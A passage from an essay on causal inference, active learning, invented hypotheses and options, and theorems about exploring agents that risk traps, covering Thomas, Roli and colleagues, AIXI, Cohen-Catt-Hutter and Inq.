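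With only two variables, a learner can use an assumption about the noise to infer which one causes the other. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose a pump controls a lamp but runs only 20% of the time, and the lamp is wrong 10% of the time whether the pump is on or off. If we predict the pump from the lamp instead, we are wrong about 3% of the time when the lamp is off and 31% of the time when it is on. The error rate is constant only when we predict the lamp from the pump, so the learner infers that the pump controls the lamp.

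In the original log, the error rate is 10% in both directions, and the method gives no answer. Peters and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare. The method can also give a wrong answer when its assumption of additive noise is false. If the lamp controlled the pump with error rates of 3% and 31%, the log would match the last example, and the method would get the direction wrong. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise "a very substantive assumption" and finds it less natural for discrete variables like these.

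A learner can also compare different environments. Suppose the pump runs half the time in one building and 20% of the time in another. In both buildings, the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the pump is on and 10% of the time when it is off. When the lamp is lit, however, the pump is on 90% of the time in the first building and only 69% of the time in the second. The simplest explanation is that the pump controls the lamp in the same way in both buildings and the second building uses its pump less.

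Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, prove that a learner can identify causal structure from data like these. They assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and that the behaviour of the cause and the way the effect responds to it vary independently. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) finds that it is enough for either the cause's behaviour or the effect's response to vary. The learner must also know which building each entry came from. Combining the two logs without labels would produce a single table like the first one, and the learner could no longer compare the buildings.

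### What choosing questions saves

A learner that asks questions can need much less data than a passive one, even when passive data would eventually give the answer. Suppose a lamp lights when a dial is above some threshold between 0 and 1, and a learner wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. A passive learner sees the lamp's state at random settings. It needs on the order of 1,000 observations before it is likely to have seen settings within 0.001 of the threshold on both sides.

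An active learner can start at 0.5. If the lamp stays dark, the threshold is higher, so it tries 0.75 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten questions the range is $1/2^{10}$, or slightly less than 0.001. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about 20 questions, compared with about a million random settings. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes this as an exponential improvement. For a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of labelled examples needed falls from order $1/\varepsilon$ to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

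Choosing questions doesn't help this much on every problem. Suppose the dial has 1,000 settings and the lamp lights at only one of them. Trying a dark setting rules out only that setting, so even an active learner needs about 500 questions on average. Wang and Dughmi use a similar example to show that choosing questions gives no exponential saving when the learner must find an interval that could be anywhere and arbitrarily narrow.

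In some problems, the saving depends on what the learner may ask. Suppose a straight line divides a square into two regions, and the learner has to find the line by asking which region various points are in. If it can ask only about points from a given collection, those points may lie along a curve so that a line could separate any one of them from the rest. The learner is then back to looking for one setting in 1,000. But if it can ask about any point in the square, it can use a strategy similar to halving the range, and Wang and Dughmi report that the exponential saving returns. The saving also depends on how the data are distributed. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves an exponential saving for dividing lines when the points follow certain smooth distributions, including the bell curve.

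*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) reviews results by Sanjoy Dasgupta showing that, for many problems, active learning is no better than passive learning in the worst case. Later work found that active learning compares better if the learner doesn't have to confirm that its answer is accurate. Suppose the lamp lights over a band that covers a tenth of the dial. A learner that tries random settings will find the band after about ten tries. It can then find each end to within 0.001 with about ten more tries per end, for a total of around 30. But a learner that has seen only dark settings can't tell whether the band is very narrow or doesn't exist, so it can't be sure when to stop.

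Noise also reduces the benefit. If the lamp lights 51% of the time just above the threshold and 49% of the time just below it, the learner may need thousands of trials at a single setting to tell whether that setting is above or below the threshold. Zhu (2023) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that most guarantees for active learning assume little noise. He restores the exponential saving without this assumption by letting the learner decline to answer uncertain cases for a small penalty.

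An active learner's advantage here is that it needs less data, since a passive learner with enough data would also find the threshold. This advantage matters most for definitions of intelligence that include efficiency. Bennett, for example, includes how quickly a system adapts, and points out that inefficient learners do badly in unusual cases because there are few examples of those cases to learn from. The pump and lamp problem is different because a passive learner may never find the answer.

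### A policy that asks questions is also a function

Function approximation can include learning which questions to ask, although people who say that intelligence must be more than function approximation sometimes give asking questions as an example of what is missing. The strategy for finding the lamp's threshold is a function that takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question. If the lamp was dark at 0.5 and lit at 0.75, the next setting to try is 0.625. A neural network could learn this function from a large collection of recorded searches. Wang and Dughmi's definition of active learning likewise allows each question to depend on everything the learner has asked and seen.

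Bennett divides the basic tools of AI into search and approximation, by which he means function approximation. Search builds a solution within a given structure. For example, a route planner tries combinations of turns on a map until it finds one that reaches the destination. Some systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used search to explore possible sequences of moves, and neural networks to estimate how likely each was to lead to a win.

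It would be easy to assume that search is the inquiring half of this division, but a route planner learns nothing about the roads that isn't already on its map. Either tool can be used with or without inquiry:

| | The learner's acts don't affect its data | The learner's acts affect its data |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | A network fits a fixed set of labelled images | A network picks which images a person should label next |
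| Search | A program looks for causal diagrams that fit an old log | A program looks for the experiment that would rule out the most diagrams, and runs it |

Only the difference between the columns matters for this argument. Bennett's artificial scientist belongs in the right-hand column because it has to plan and perform experiments, and Bennett expects it to combine both tools.

This reply shows that a function approximator can inquire, but not that fitting recorded behaviour will make it inquire well. Thomas points out that the questions people ask language models depend on notes and background knowledge that the model can't see. Suppose an expert already knows the threshold is above 0.8 and so starts every search at 0.9. A network that copied the expert would start at 0.9 too, even on dials where this made no sense. Good imitation therefore requires records that include the reasons for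 each question, or enough variety for the network to infer them. The difficulty is practical, and some passively trained systems have learned to run useful experiments.

### Other people's experiments

A passive learner's data can also include the results of other people's interventions. Suppose someone has written in the margin of the log, "Switched the pump on by hand ten times. Lamp lit nine times." A learner that believes this note and understands that someone set the pump by hand gets the same odds of 40 to 1 as the agent that did the experiment itself.

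Text from the internet contains many reports like this, and the scientific measurements that Huh and colleagues imagine adding would contain more. Thomas says that published conversations between people and language models are "neither purely observational nor stationary", because people choose what to ask and what to keep. His argument about observationally equivalent worlds is valid, but it applies only to data without interventions, and the text used to train language models includes data from interventions.

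One problem with relying on other people's experiments is that people tend to keep and publish successes. Suppose the pump has no effect on the lamp and 1,000 technicians each switch it on ten times. About 11 of them will see the lamp light at least nine times by chance. If only those 11 write down their results, a reader who doesn't allow for this will become almost certain that the pump controls the lamp. The other technicians' results would correct the mistake, but they aren't in the record. A learner that could test the pump itself would soon discover that it has no effect.

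It's also possible that nobody has done the experiment the learner needs. The painting-cleaning machine had a record of 100 restorations, and a longer record would have given it a better estimate of how often the solvent does damage. But if nobody has tested this painting, and nothing visible distinguishes it from the ones that were damaged, only a new test can show whether its paint is soluble. The machine could ask a conservator to do the test, but asking is also an action that affects what data it gets.

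### A narrower fourth step

A function fitted to given data can be a policy for seeking information and preserving options, since the data can include experiments and the policy can call for new ones. For example, a network trained on records of careful painting restorers could learn to test a corner before cleaning the whole canvas. The fourth step of the argument, that fitting given data and updating on given evidence secure neither the information nor the options an agent needs, is therefore false as a claim about function approximation in general.

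The step is more plausible as a claim about systems that stay passive. They generally can't learn what actions would do from data without interventions, unless they make assumptions, for example about noise, or can compare different environments. They can learn a great deal about the effects of actions from data that include interventions, but they still can't discover facts about a new situation if those facts are neither recorded nor implied by what is known.

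This narrower claim is enough to support the part of the conclusion about seeking information, at least for agents that must deal with new situations on their own. Those agents could still have been trained entirely on other people's data, without experimenting themselves. The claim also doesn't show that they need anything besides function approximation. Thomas argues separately that they do, on the grounds that training never adds to the hypotheses a model can express.

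## Whether hypotheses and actions can be listed in advance

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a set of actions, and follows a theory for choosing among them. Thomas thinks this leaves out the most important part of intelligence, which is coming up with hypotheses outside the set. Other critics make a similar complaint about actions.

### Conjecture and criticism

The pump and the lamp agree in 90% of the log's entries. Suppose a hidden timer controls both, but an agent considers only two explanations, that the pump controls the lamp and that the lamp controls the pump. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5. It sets the pump by hand 100 times and then the lamp 100 times. In each set of 100 trials, the two agree 50 times.

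The two explanations each fit one set of trials and fit the other equally badly, so both stay at a probability of 0.5 although both are false. If the agent had also considered a timer, the trials would have favoured it over either explanation by more than $10^{22}$ to 1. Thomas calls such an error unreachable. More data will not correct it, because the agent's hypothesis space doesn't include the right explanation.

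Thomas draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose conjectures that don't follow from their observations and then try hard to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good conjecture explains what we see by unseen mechanisms and is hard to vary without spoiling the explanation. The timer is a conjecture in this sense, since it doesn't appear in the log.

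Thomas sees conditionalisation as only one way of criticising conjectures. Another is to compare a hypothesis directly with the data. In one set of trials, each of the agent's explanations predicted about 90 agreements, but there were only 50. The agent should be able to infer from this that something is missing, but not what.

He also uses an argument by Popper and David Miller that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

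$$P(H \mid E) - P(H) = \frac{P(H \wedge E)\,P(\neg E)}{P(E)} - P(H \wedge \neg E)$$

Thomas reads the first term as support for what $H$ shares with $E$, and the second as a loss for the rest of $H$.

The formula is correct, but a Bayesian can still learn about things it hasn't observed. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a solvent is safe for a whole painting, with a probability of 0.5. If $H$ is false, the solvent is safe for each patch independently with a probability of 0.5. Let $E$ be the observation that it is safe on one patch. Then $P(E) = 0.75$, and observing $E$ raises the probability of $H$ to 0.67. Because $H$ entails $E$, the second term is zero and the whole rise counts as overlap. But the probability that the solvent is safe on an untested patch also rises, from 0.75 to 0.83.

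The agent could learn this only because its starting probabilities linked the patches, and a follower of Popper can call that link the conjecture. So the formula adds little to the simpler point that the hypotheses have to come from somewhere.

### Whether training closes the space

Thomas compares language models to pocket calculators, which contain knowledge of arithmetic but never acquire a new method. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its design fixes its architecture, its vocabulary and how much text it can take in at once. Thomas defines its hypothesis space as every way of assigning these probabilities that some setting of its parameters would produce. Training changes the setting but doesn't enlarge the space, and neither does letting the model compute for longer before it answers. To enlarge it, someone has to change the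 design, for example by adding an external memory.

This is true, but a hypothesis can be in the space without anyone having thought of it. A programming language also has a fixed set of possible programs, and people still write new ones every day.

Thomas's definition also leaves out hypotheses that a model writes in words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, some of which express the hypothesis that a timer controls the pump and the lamp. A model can write such a sentence without any change to its architecture. Thomas could reply that the model learns nothing if its parameters stay the same. But he allows that a system with machinery for modifying itself could change its own hypothesis space. His argument is therefore strongest against a model that is trained once and not changed afterwards.

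If a fixed space of hypotheses made invention impossible, people probably couldn't invent either, since a brain of limited size can be in only a limited range of states. Invention depends on whether a system can reach useful hypotheses that nobody has given it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss this problem as a possible "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. They also argue that AI's achievements so far mostly come from combining familiar ideas or exploring existing conceptual spaces rather than creating new ones. AlphaGo's most famous move, for example, surprised experts but was within the existing rules of Go.

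The old-science example is a thought experiment that compares a model limited to text with a society that had telescopes, laboratories and centuries to use them. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system may need to interact with the physical world to form new concepts. They treat the barrier as an open question and do not claim that it is permanent.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a parallel argument about actions. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an environment presents to an agent with goals. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and secure it with duct tape. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine bottle holder, and its corner can be used to crack a coconut.

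They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because these depend on the changing goals and abilities of whoever is using it. We also can't deduce one use from another. An engine block's weight makes it a good paperweight, but we can't infer anything about its corners from its weight. An algorithm, they say, can only draw conclusions from the objects, properties and relations it starts with, which make up its ontology. It could work out how to open a coconut with the block only if its ontology included the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. A Bayesian program that was improving engine blocks as paperweights would never discover that they can open coconuts.

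Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to LEGO bricks, which can form a vast number of structures, but only by connecting in predefined ways. If we add sticky tape and a cutter, we can no longer say in advance what the pieces are or how they fit together. They believe that organisms, unlike algorithms, can handle such a world, and conclude that no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

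They trace the difference to goals. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, so things matter to them, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from its designers. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a contrast between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and the large world, where organisms must first work out what is relevant. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) draws the same contrast, and Jaeger still defends it, according to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

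Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the "historicity of internal organization". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that this phrase just means memory, and that language models have plenty of it in their parameters. The reply seems right about history, but it doesn't address whether a system can have goals of its own. Even so, an agent could still find a new way to achieve a goal that someone else gave it.

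### New options from old actions

Roli and colleagues test their argument on a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. They accept that the robot might hit the block while moving randomly and discover that the block is hard and sharp. But they argue that the robot wouldn't know these properties were useful, or whether it was getting closer to its goal, so any success would be "blind luck".

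Nobody can describe every use of an object in advance, but a robot's primitive actions are easy to list, which weakens the claim that algorithms cannot find unlisted uses. Suppose a robot has ten motor commands and needs the right sequence of 12 to crack a nut with an engine block. A short program can generate all $10^{12}$ sequences without a list of uses for engine blocks. The remaining problem is how to search those sequences efficiently.

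The robot needs far fewer attempts if it knows what progress looks like. Suppose opening the coconut takes three steps, and a random attempt at each step has a 1% chance of being right. If the robot can tell when it has completed a step, it will need about 300 attempts on average. If it gets no feedback until the end, it will need about a million attempts at the whole sequence.

A robot that had dropped eggs and cups on various surfaces might predict from that experience that a hard corner would crack a coconut, even though nobody had told it. Roli and colleagues could say that the use was then already implied by the robot's ontology. But by that standard, a person who knew that hard corners break shells would not discover a new use either.

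An agent can gain effective options in this way without gaining any primitive actions. For example, suppose an agent can only press keys, at five per second, and has an hour to rename 10,000 files. At 20 key presses per file, renaming them one at a time would take about 11 hours. If the agent instead writes a 400-character program to rename them, it can finish well within the hour using the same keys.

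Combining tools can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has two 60-centimetre sticks and wants to reach some fruit a metre away. It can't reach the fruit in a single move until it has tied the sticks together. Tying them therefore gives the agent a new option if we count only what it can do in its next move. If we look several moves ahead, the agent could always reach the fruit, though it may not have known how.

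An ordinary Bayesian planner can handle both cases if its model predicts what the program or the joined stick will do. It values the program for the renamed files, just as the agent in the small bandit problem values trying act A for what it may reveal. The planner fails when its model omits the relevant effect. For example, an agent that represents sticks only as things to burn will never plan to tie them together.

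### A prior over every computable world

The most ambitious Bayesian reply is to leave nothing computable out. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a program could produce. After a history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards, the weight of an environment $\mu$ is

$$w(\mu \mid h) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(h)$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $\mu(h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ gives to the observations and rewards in $h$, given the agent's actions. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all environments using these weights. Before it has observed anything, this average is the same sum that Legg and Hutter use to define universal intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score on their measure.

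An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If each observation is twice as likely in the longer program's environment, the two will have equal weight after ten observations. Conditionalisation alone can therefore lead AIXI to assign a high probability to a complicated mechanism that started with a very low one. AIXI doesn't have to invent the timer, because programs with timers were in its hypothesis space from the start. It also doesn't need a list of uses for engine blocks, because a program that simulates the block and the coconut implies what will happen when they collide.

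Like the agent in the small bandit problem, AIXI explores without needing a bonus for novelty, as Genewein and colleagues point out. However, its starting weights can still lead it to explore badly.

But AIXI is uncomputable. Programs can approximate it from below and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for small gains. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because its hypothesis space contains only computable environments. Genewein and colleagues describe a recent extension of the theory in which the environment can contain other universal agents.

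No computable Bayesian agent can consider every computable world. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a world that runs the program and always produces the opposite digit. This world is computable, and the program gets every digit wrong. A Bayesian predictor that gave this world any probability would eventually learn to predict it, so the program must have given it none.

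Any Bayesian machine that someone could build therefore has gaps in its hypothesis space. The gaps may not matter much, since this world was designed to defeat one particular program. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict a huge range of text can be seen as a limited approximation to AIXI's kind of prediction. Thomas sees the same kind of training as movement within a closed space. Both descriptions can be true if that space is very large. The two sides disagree about how much of what matters lies outside it.

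### Preparing for the unforeseen

A less ambitious agent can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", called a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the painting-cleaning machine gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest between soluble and insoluble paint. The swab then comes back bright blue, a result that had a probability of only one in a thousand under either ordinary hypothesis.

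The machine's conclusion depends on how likely blue was under the catch-all. If that likelihood is one in a thousand, the probability of the catch-all stays at 0.01. If it is one in ten, the probability rises to 0.5, and if it is one in two, to 0.83. The machine has no principled way to choose among these figures, because the catch-all doesn't specify what the unknown possibility is. For the same reason, it can't work out how much a wipe would be worth if the catch-all were true. The catch-all might still help by making the machine stop and ask a conservator. The economist G. L. S. Shackle abandoned probability for such cases and developed a measure of potential surprise instead.

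The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should keep the ratios between its old probabilities the same, a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If the machine gives soluble paint a probability of 0.05 and insoluble paint 0.95, and then realises that the solvent might leave the paint in place but turn it cloudy, it might give this new possibility 0.2. The old probabilities then shrink to 0.04 and 0.76, still in the ratio 1 to 19. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 or account for how the machine came to think of clouding.

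Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose a detective thinks the cook and the gardener are equally likely to have stolen a ring. It then occurs to her that the thief could have climbed a drainpipe, and she remembers that the gardener is a good climber. She now has more reason to suspect the gardener, although she has received no new evidence. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that no general rule of this conservative kind governs growing awareness. Some defenders of orthodox Bayesianism deny that the theory needs amending, and treat new possibilities as finer divisions of ones the agent already had.

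Steele and Stefánsson also point out that new possibilities take agents by surprise, but agents learn which situations are likely to produce such surprises. *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, a review of their book, gives the example of a policy-maker who is deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and doesn't know all the possible consequences. She can't assign a probability to a consequence she hasn't thought of, but she may reasonably expect more surprises from reflecting sunlight than from repairing a road.

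An agent can have a reason to keep options open even when it can't say what they are for. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, extends Kreps's approach to choices that lead to different menus, or sets of options, in different states of the world. He interprets a person's uncertainty about their future preferences as reflecting their expectation that unforeseen contingencies will arise, and characterises people who maximise the expected value of their later choice. His central condition is a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

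For example, a hiker might remember that duct tape solved an unexpected problem on three of her last ten trips. If a solution is typically worth 10 to her and the inconvenience of carrying the tape is 1, taking it is worth about 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. She can work this out without knowing whether a boot or a tent will break, but she does need to know that tape exists and that she can pack it. Nehring's theory helps an agent value a menu, but it doesn't explain how the agent could think of an item that was never on one.

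### Looking for new data and new tasks

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* examines the same problem by looking at what a system learns from. A model trained on a fixed dataset will miss facts that the dataset leaves out and will become outdated as the world changes. Learning by trial and error in a simulator does not solve this if the simulator is also fixed. For example, the game NetHack can produce a great variety of levels, but a system that plays it will only encounter what the game can produce.

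The paper recommends two nested processes. The inner one trains the system on the current data or simulator, and the outer one keeps looking for new data and tasks, ideally just beyond what the system can already do. Its main example is a virtual assistant that would have to keep exploring new products, events and kinds of request to stay useful.

The paper's claim that general intelligence requires such exploration depends on an unusual definition. The paper counts one system as more general than another if the first performs acceptably on more tasks and does at least as well on every task the other can do. It equates general intelligence with continual improvement in this sense, and says that an improving system will eventually overtake any that is not improving.

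This doesn't follow if there are endlessly many tasks. Suppose one system can only translate Latin, and another learns a new board game every week but never learns Latin. The second system keeps improving forever, yet it never becomes more general than the first by the paper's definition. The definition also excludes a system that can already do everything people can do but has stopped improving, which would be generally intelligent under a definition based on what a system can do now.

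The practical advice has held up better. Genewein and colleagues report that training in simulated environments and on data from a system's own interactions has become important, and that AI coding assistants can help build new simulators. They cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. A fixed task generator is still a fixed simulator in the 2022 paper's sense, however many tasks it produces. A system that writes its own simulators is less restricted, because a general programming language can express any computable simulator. The difficulty is then choosing simulators that teach something useful about the world.

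### Beyond small worlds

Bayesian theory can explain why an agent should look for options it can't yet describe. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of utility for each hour it experiments with tools, and one hour in five has produced a new technique worth 10 units. Another hour is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit on average, so the agent should keep experimenting. The theory treats the search as an act like any other, but it doesn't specify what to try during that hour or provide the idea that makes it worthwhile.

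Whether Bayesian theory covers enlarging options therefore depends on the version of the theory. Even a small-world version covers building a new tool if the agent's model already implies that the tool will work. If the idea is missing from the model, AIXI's version still covers building the tool as long as the world is computable, but no machine can implement that version. Any agent that could exist needs a way to produce new hypotheses and plans, as well as a rule for updating and choosing among them. Preserving options usually requires less, because an agent can learn from experience that a flexible tool is worth keeping before knowing what the tool will be used for.

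None of this shows that algorithms cannot produce new ideas. A program can vary old designs at random, combine parts of different theories or ask a language model for suggestions, and then test the results. Roli and colleagues would say the program is still working within the possibilities its designers gave it. But if the program controls a robot, and those possibilities include every sequence of movements the robot can make, they also include cracking a coconut on an engine block.

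## When seeking information destroys options

An agent that spends an hour experimenting with tools usually loses only the hour, but other experiments can eliminate all its future options. Suppose an agent faces a row of untested levers, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying whoever pulls it. An agent that pulls $n$ levers survives with probability $0.99^n$, which is 0.90 for 10 levers and 0.37 for 100. An agent that pulls all 100 to learn what they do will probably not survive to use what it learns.

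A fatal lever is a trap because an agent that pulls it can never regain the options it had before. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and examine what happens to an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning to act well.

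### Doing as well as possible from here

An agent that starts out ignorant can't be expected to do as well as one that knew its environment all along. A more modest standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent to eventually do as well as the best policy could from the situation the agent is in by then.

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a policy be a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on. Write $V_t$ for the value of the agent's own policy at step $t$, and $V^*_t$ for the value of the best policy from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

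$$V^*_t - V_t \to 0$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates the difference with two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. An agent pulls the worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By step 1,024 it has made only 11 bad pulls, so its average gap is small and keeps shrinking. But each new bad pull reopens the gap by the same amount, so the agent meets only the weak standard.

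Neither standard measures what the agent has already lost. In a trap where every reward is zero, $V_t$ and $V^*_t$ are both zero, so the agent counts as acting optimally.

### Why a thorough explorer meets every danger

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal rewards forever. They call this the No Heaven Assumption.

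Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps returning to a room with a red lever. The highest value it ever achieves is 0.6. Suppose also that it has pulled the lever three times and never pulls it again.

A second environment could behave exactly like the actual one until the fourth pull, which brings a reward of 1 forever. If the agent never makes that pull, it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment, the best available value is then 1 every time the agent enters the room, but the agent gets at most 0.6. Because this gap never shrinks to zero, the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. The second environment is computable, so this contradicts our assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The agent must therefore pull the lever a fourth time.

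The same argument applies to the fifth pull, every later one, and longer plans. Cohen and colleagues call the general result the Try Everything Lemma. It states that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will carry out every computable plan from it, for any number of steps, infinitely many times.

One of those plans may be fatal. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some plan has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent. After $N$ separate attempts, the probability that the agent has survived is at most

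$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.00004. The attempts never end, so the agent is certain to be destroyed unless such opportunities stop arising. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents could also survive if the dangerous opportunities kept recurring but made up a smaller and smaller share of their time.

The proof holds whatever the event is. If the agent has the power to ruin an option for good, it will eventually either ruin that option or lose the power to do so.

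### What the theorem does not cover

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if nothing it does can lead to its own destruction any longer. They argue that losing this ability usually means losing many others, and point out that staff at mental hospitals know a pen gives someone the capacity to destroy themselves. They accept that the label doesn't suit a chess program, which never had this ability.

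The label can mislead in other cases. Suppose the first lever is fatal with probability 1/4, the next with probability 1/9, the next with probability 1/16, and so on. An agent that kept pulling new levers forever would survive with probability 1/2. If there were no other dangers, its destruction would count as "inaccessible", because the risk eventually falls below any fixed positive $\varepsilon$. Yet a surviving agent could pull every lever. Similarly, a fence at the edge of a cliff might make a fatal fall inaccessible without preventing anything the agent wanted to do.

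The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. For example, an agent might pull a new lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, where each new lever has a 1% chance of being fatal. It never permanently stops exploring, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually. But after a million steps it has pulled only about 14 levers on average and has an 87% chance of being alive. That chance falls to 37% only after about $10^{43}$ steps. This schedule would miss some things that an asymptotically optimal agent has to discover, though it does show that certain destruction in the limit may matter little for an agent with a finite life.

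The theorem concerns agents with a guarantee that holds in every computable environment, but an agent can seek information without one. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. He gave up asymptotic optimality by not finding out, but he kept his other options.

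### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can also choose not to seek information. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to it giving 0 forever. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

At the very beginning, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay is then 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

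$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.46$$

where 0.45 is the value of losing one step's reward and then returning to the safe action. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the uncertain action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never know. Leike reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that the problem is general: no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

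In this example the agent stops for a good reason, given its beliefs. A bad prior can stop an agent before it has learned anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct such a prior for AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment. They start with any computable policy, which we can call the routine. Write $\xi$ for AIXI's usual mixture of environments, and $\nu$ for an environment that behaves just like $\xi$ while the agent follows the routine but pays 0 forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

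$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of about 0.91. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, even if it would bring a perfect reward under $\xi$. So an agent that expects more than 0.1 from the routine will stick to it.

Experience can't correct this belief. While the agent follows the routine, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so conditionalisation leaves their probabilities unchanged. The agent could discover that the punishment isn't real only by deviating, which it considers too dangerous. In Leike's example, an agent must predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and its routine gets one digit in three right. AIXI with this prior would keep to the routine, although guessing at random would get half the digits right.

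AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that with a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The change to the prior can look small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight of the usual mixture falls by a factor of 11, equivalent to making every program about 3.5 bits longer.

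A defender of AIXI could reply that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike agrees that the programming languages behind it should count as unnatural, but notes that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The fearful prior is also not always a mistake, because it would let the agent outlive a more adventurous one if deviating really did lead to a trap.

### Adding exploration back

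*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests easing the problem by adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value goes to zero.

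He also shows how the extra exploration can harm an agent. Suppose one lever is known to give a reward of 0.99, and among 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step stays with the known lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and then needs roughly 5,000 more pulls to make up the lost reward. If each untried lever also had a 1% chance of being fatal, about four agents in ten would die during the search.

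*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq measures learning by how much an observation would change the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments.

Some discoveries take several steps, so Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to yield as much information as possible. At each step, the probability that it takes the action prescribed by an $m$-step expedition is

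$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2 and a two-step expedition to 1/12 per step. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue, because a commitment to long expeditions would repeatedly lower its value. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

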